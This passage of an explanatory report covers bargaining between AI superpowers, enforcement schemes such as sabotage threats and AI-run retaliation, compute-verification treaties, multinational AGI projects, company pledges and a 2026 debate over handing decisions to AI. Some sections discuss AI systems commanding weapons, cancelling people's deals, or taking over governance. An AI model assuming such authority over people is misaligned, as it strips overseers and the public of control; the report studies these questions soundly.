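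The last column applies Nash's bargaining rule to Forethought's numbers. The weaker side's share is slightly larger than its chance of winning. A country with a 10% chance of getting everything could trade that chance for a guaranteed 11.5% share.

These gains depend heavily on how quickly extra units lose value to each side. If r units were worth √r, the even gamble would be worth as much as a guaranteed 2,550 units, and the gain would fall to 4,900. If both sides valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth slightly more than 5,000 units to each, and no division would satisfy them both. A government that wanted to fill every galaxy with its own ideology would therefore have no reason to sign, unless the race itself was likely to cause heavy losses.

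Forethought argues that a country that is behind is usually mistaken to delay a deal in the hope of better terms. If both sides are rational and share the same information, neither can expect the odds to move in its favour, because their current estimates already account for any trend they can foresee. But the gain from a deal falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move back by the same amount. For example, if the odds are even today and news next year will give one side or the other a 90% chance of winning, waiting reduces the expected gain from 9,800 to 6,016.

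The side that is ahead has more reason to wait, since its bargaining position improves on average over time. The weaker side can offer it a larger share to sign an agreement now, and both can still be better off than if they waited.

The example assumes that both governments expect one of them to dominate if they don't make a deal. A government that expects technology to spread, as it did after Britain industrialised, has little reason to promise away half of its future. By the time it changed its mind, the two governments' odds of winning might no longer be close to even.

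### Private bets on the future

Individuals could make early deals too. A cautious person and a bold one might each expect to own 100 units if private owners can buy resources in space, and 10 if they can't, with an even chance of either. The cautious person could agree to give the bold one 30 units in the first case and receive 8 in the second. The bold person's expected holding would rise from 55 units to 66. The cautious person, who has logarithmic preferences, would value their prospects as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6 without the deal.

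People can also bet on moral questions. Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a moral view is correct, and that resources would do a hundred times as much good if it were. She could agree to give up resources if the view is wrong in exchange for receiving more if it is right. If she trades with one equally rich person who has no strong view, she can almost double the good she expects to do. In a large market where few people share her concern, she can increase it about ninefold. This is another gain from trade that two superpowers couldn't achieve by themselves.

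Somebody would have to decide which moral view had proved correct. Forethought suggests that both sides could choose an AI system in advance and accept its answer, and that the deal could lapse if the system reached no clear conclusion. Current law is also an obstacle, because courts in most common-law countries won't enforce a sale of income from a contract that doesn't exist yet. So if a government later gave every citizen a share of the stars, people could have bet only what they owned beforehand, which might be tiny by comparison.

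### Keeping the winner to its word

A deal between superpowers is an especially clear case of the commitment problem, because the winner could take everything by breaking it. The reliability of enforcement the deal needs depends on each side's odds of winning when they sign. Suppose that a country whose partner cheats ends up with 1 unit. At even odds, an equal split is still worth signing if the risk of betrayal is below about 46%. A country with a 90% chance of winning gives up much more by signing, so it would accept the same split only if the risk were below 3%. Crude safeguards might therefore be enough for a deal signed early, while the odds are close to even, but a deal signed after one side has pulled far ahead would need nearly perfect ones.

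One way to enforce a deal is for both sides to grow at the same pace and retaliate whenever the other gets ahead. This works only if each side can see what the other is building, neither can win with a single move, and both care enough about the future to forgo a quick gain. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites and inspections to monitor each other when they limited their nuclear weapons. The method fails if one side secretly develops something decisive, because the other side will notice too late to retaliate.

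Both sides could also agree to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither could attack without expecting devastating retaliation. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an equivalent for AI in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that might lead to domination, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Each would also deliberately keep its own data centres open to attack.

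Sabotage works only while the facilities that matter are visible and fragile. A leader's AI systems could repair the weaknesses that made sabotage possible, or find methods that need so little computing power that a large data centre is no longer necessary. A strike that a government expected to stay limited might also start a war.

AI could make promises harder to break. Each country could hand the decision to retaliate to an AI system that would punish cheating even if its own government no longer wanted to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a much cruder system, Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. An AI version could answer small violations with small penalties. A country could even install a system that would damage its own economy if its government broke the treaty. But the other side would have to verify that the system worked as described, and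 a country that was far ahead in AI would be best able to fake one.

The two powers might instead build a joint military force, run by AI systems they had both helped design, to punish whichever side broke the deal. In the past, anyone who captured such a force could have ruled the world. Forethought thinks AI systems might be much harder to capture than human generals. The force would also have to keep up with the countries it policed. If their economies grew a hundredfold in five years and the force's budget stayed the same, it would soon be too weak to stop either country.

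Countries can discourage betrayal by merging some of their functions, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed that rival powers develop frontier AI together for a similar reason. If each holds parts of the system that the other can't quickly replace, neither can leave without losing much of what it wants. This protection ends once one side's AI can make the parts the other side holds.

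Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine several of them. Methods that depend on threats or mutual need weaken as one side pulls ahead, but a country that received chips or factories at the start could keep them.

### Checking what the other side is building

Most of these methods require each side to know how much computing power the other has and how it uses it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how each side might check this. Its draft treaty aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely, but a power-sharing deal would need similar checks.

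Under the draft treaty, countries would find existing AI chips through company records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum.

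Better algorithms would gradually undermine such a limit. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halved each year, a training run at the limit in five years would achieve as much as one 32 times larger would today. The draft therefore also restricts some research on algorithms. Because this research is much easier to hide than a data centre, the draft relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations.

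A halt of this kind could also preserve the uncertainty that an early deal depends on, because neither side would improve its odds as quickly. It would have to cover other countries too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China both stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

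The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's governing council, so the treaty would itself give two governments a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that it could make authoritarian rule easier in some ways, though they think the present course is riskier. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist.

### Whether to wait for wiser decisions

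Many people who worry about lock-in want to postpone big decisions until after an intelligence explosion, when they will know more and have had time to reflect. An early deal would commit people before then. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and had never owned shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Someone who sold a claim to a galaxy before understanding its value might make the same mistake, and in a world where machines did all the work, they could never earn it back.

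As safeguards, Forethought suggests requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, or letting them commit only a tenth of their future resources. It also suggests that a later AI system could cancel a deal if it judged that someone had reasoned badly at the time, rather than simply lost the bet. Those two cases would be hard to tell apart, and the AI system would have a great deal of power over everyone's property.

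Postponing a private bet on moral philosophy is usually better, because most people lose little by waiting and could lose nearly everything by betting hastily. Waiting is more dangerous for two rival powers, because the race continues while they reflect, and the winner may not care what they have concluded. A deal that only divided resources would let each side decide later how to use its share.

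But such a deal would harm everyone else. If Washington and Beijing divided the solar system between them, India and Brazil would have no claim to it and could no longer gain by playing one superpower against the other. An agreement that reserved shares for other countries would avoid some of this harm. With the preferences in the example, the two powers would lose little by agreeing to it. If each kept 4,000 units and they gave away the remaining 2,000, both would still be far better off than in a race.

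### Shared resources or a shared system

The United States and China could jointly build one superintelligent system with aims that both accepted, instead of dividing resources. Supporters argue that the two countries might need to build such a system anyway to enforce any other deal. It could also settle later disputes and would present a united front if humanity ever met a hostile civilisation. Critics would rather the two countries agreed not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus that it was safe.

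A joint system would make it harder for either government to betray the other, but both would depend on getting the system's aims right the first time. If each government kept its own resources, it could learn from the other's mistakes, and groups with unusual values could seek a deal with whichever government offered better terms. A joint system could offer similar choices only if its designers protected them.

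Successful bargaining could also lead to a single lasting power. States keep armies partly because no one can enforce their neighbours' promises. An AI system that commanded weapons and reliably followed agreed rules could enforce those promises. Governments could then save the cost of military competition by giving up their forces, and each would prefer a permanent settlement to the risk of a later defeat. A few small agreements might therefore grow quickly into one that covered all military power.

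An agreement to create a common enforcer would produce a singleton, meaning a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This would not be an extreme concentration of power if the enforcer only prevented war and its rules could change only with the consent of many countries. The terms would depend on who negotiated them. Leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally could agree to protect one another's rule and take what belonged to everybody else.

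Governments might not negotiate in time. As the stakes rise, they have more reason to compromise, but they also have more to fear from relying on a rival's promise, and a government that feared imminent defeat might attack. Much depends on whether AI makes agreements easier to verify before it makes a surprise victory possible.

### Projects that need several governments

A more familiar approach is to put the most advanced AI under the joint control of several governments. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Forethought would then prefer the project to belong to a coalition of democracies rather than a company or a single state, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could resist it.

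Forethought prefers this coalition to a project run by all countries, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from replacing a single ruler. A coalition of a hundred million people represents a hundred million times as many people as a single ruler does, and adding everyone else alive would multiply that number only by eighty. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the army could be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

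Countries would have unequal but fixed numbers of votes. With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much influence per person as the United States. With one vote per person, a country might take control by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixed votes would prevent this, but they could become very unfair as real populations changed.

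Forethought also wants the first charter to expire after a set number of years, so that members have to negotiate a new one with better information and advice. Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements. The American member had 61% of the votes at first, enough to block a proposal, but important decisions also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5%. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973, three years later than planned, and limited every member to 40% of the votes.

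Encouragingly, the United States accepted a smaller vote even though it was the leading country. But it still needed its partners, since an international satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end. A country that controlled superintelligent systems by the time the charter expired might not need anyone. Members could also start racing for a stronger position as the expiry date approached. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign, but no country used the interval to make itself dominant. A temporary charter would protect the weaker members better if the computers were spread across their territories and stopped working together when the charter lapsed.

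Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Robots and factories already in those countries would be more reliable than yearly payments, which the coalition could stop.

Forethought's two proposals are somewhat at odds. The early deal would include China as an equal partner, while the coalition of democracies would exclude it but offer it benefits. If China believed the coalition would soon dominate the world, promises of benefits might not stop it from attacking first. The coalition would probably need a separate agreement with China, made before the coalition's lead became too large.

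### What companies and governments have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that would harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. This was a kind of deal made long before anyone knew who would lead, but it bound only OpenAI and left the details for later.

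Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, directs them to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. The aim is for refusals by AI systems to replace refusals by soldiers and officials. However, Anthropic can rewrite the constitution and retrain the models, so this protection is weaker against the company's own leaders than against its customers.

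*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord's terms as instructions for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

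In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. The wait would allow at most four to six rounds of self-improvement a year, even if development itself took no time.

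The outline is mainly about safety, but parts of it would also make a sudden private takeover harder. Evaluators could discover a hidden lead, and the waiting period would give competitors and officials time to respond. The outline would do less to restrain the government, which would gain new power over every AI company. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and supports keeping export controls on chips, so the plan is far from an equal split with China. The White House has already taken a smaller step by agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

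David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses that build small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

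Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection to the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf argued that even if Anthropic's concern was sincere, it was a poor choice to set the pace for everyone else because it was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

A company can support a rule both because it is useful and because it hurts competitors, so the rule has to be judged by its details rather than by the company's motives. A law that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would spare most small businesses, but it could still make it harder for a new company to challenge the leaders. If only two or three developers survived, the industry might be both safer and more concentrated.

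OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for companies to prove that their safeguards work before going further. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. None of this was law by early December. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected laws to be easier to pass once Democrats took control of Congress in January, though the White House might still resist.

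### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November, AI leaders publicly debated whether people should ever hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing disease, humanity will hand over authority and in many cases should. They compare this to self-driving cars, which people have good reason to use once the cars are safer than human drivers.

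Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and in 2024 had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, now head of AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said that people should keep control over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

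Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished an AI system that governs society from one that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Axios, which had published the original report, stood by it. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

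His distinction is clear for a cancer drug but less so for public administration. An AI system that calculates welfare payments is completing a task. If it also decides who deserves them, and no official understands its decisions well enough to overrule it, it is governing. People then keep their bargaining power only if a legislature or court can tell when the system's instructions should change and can change them.

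The dispute was mostly about whether people or machines would be in control, which leaves open how many people would be. A dictator whose AI systems obeyed every order would satisfy a demand for human control. Amodei's demand for legitimate democratic processes is stricter, because it requires voters and their representatives to keep a say. It would still exclude citizens of other countries, unless their governments had secured a share of the votes, resources or machines beforehand.
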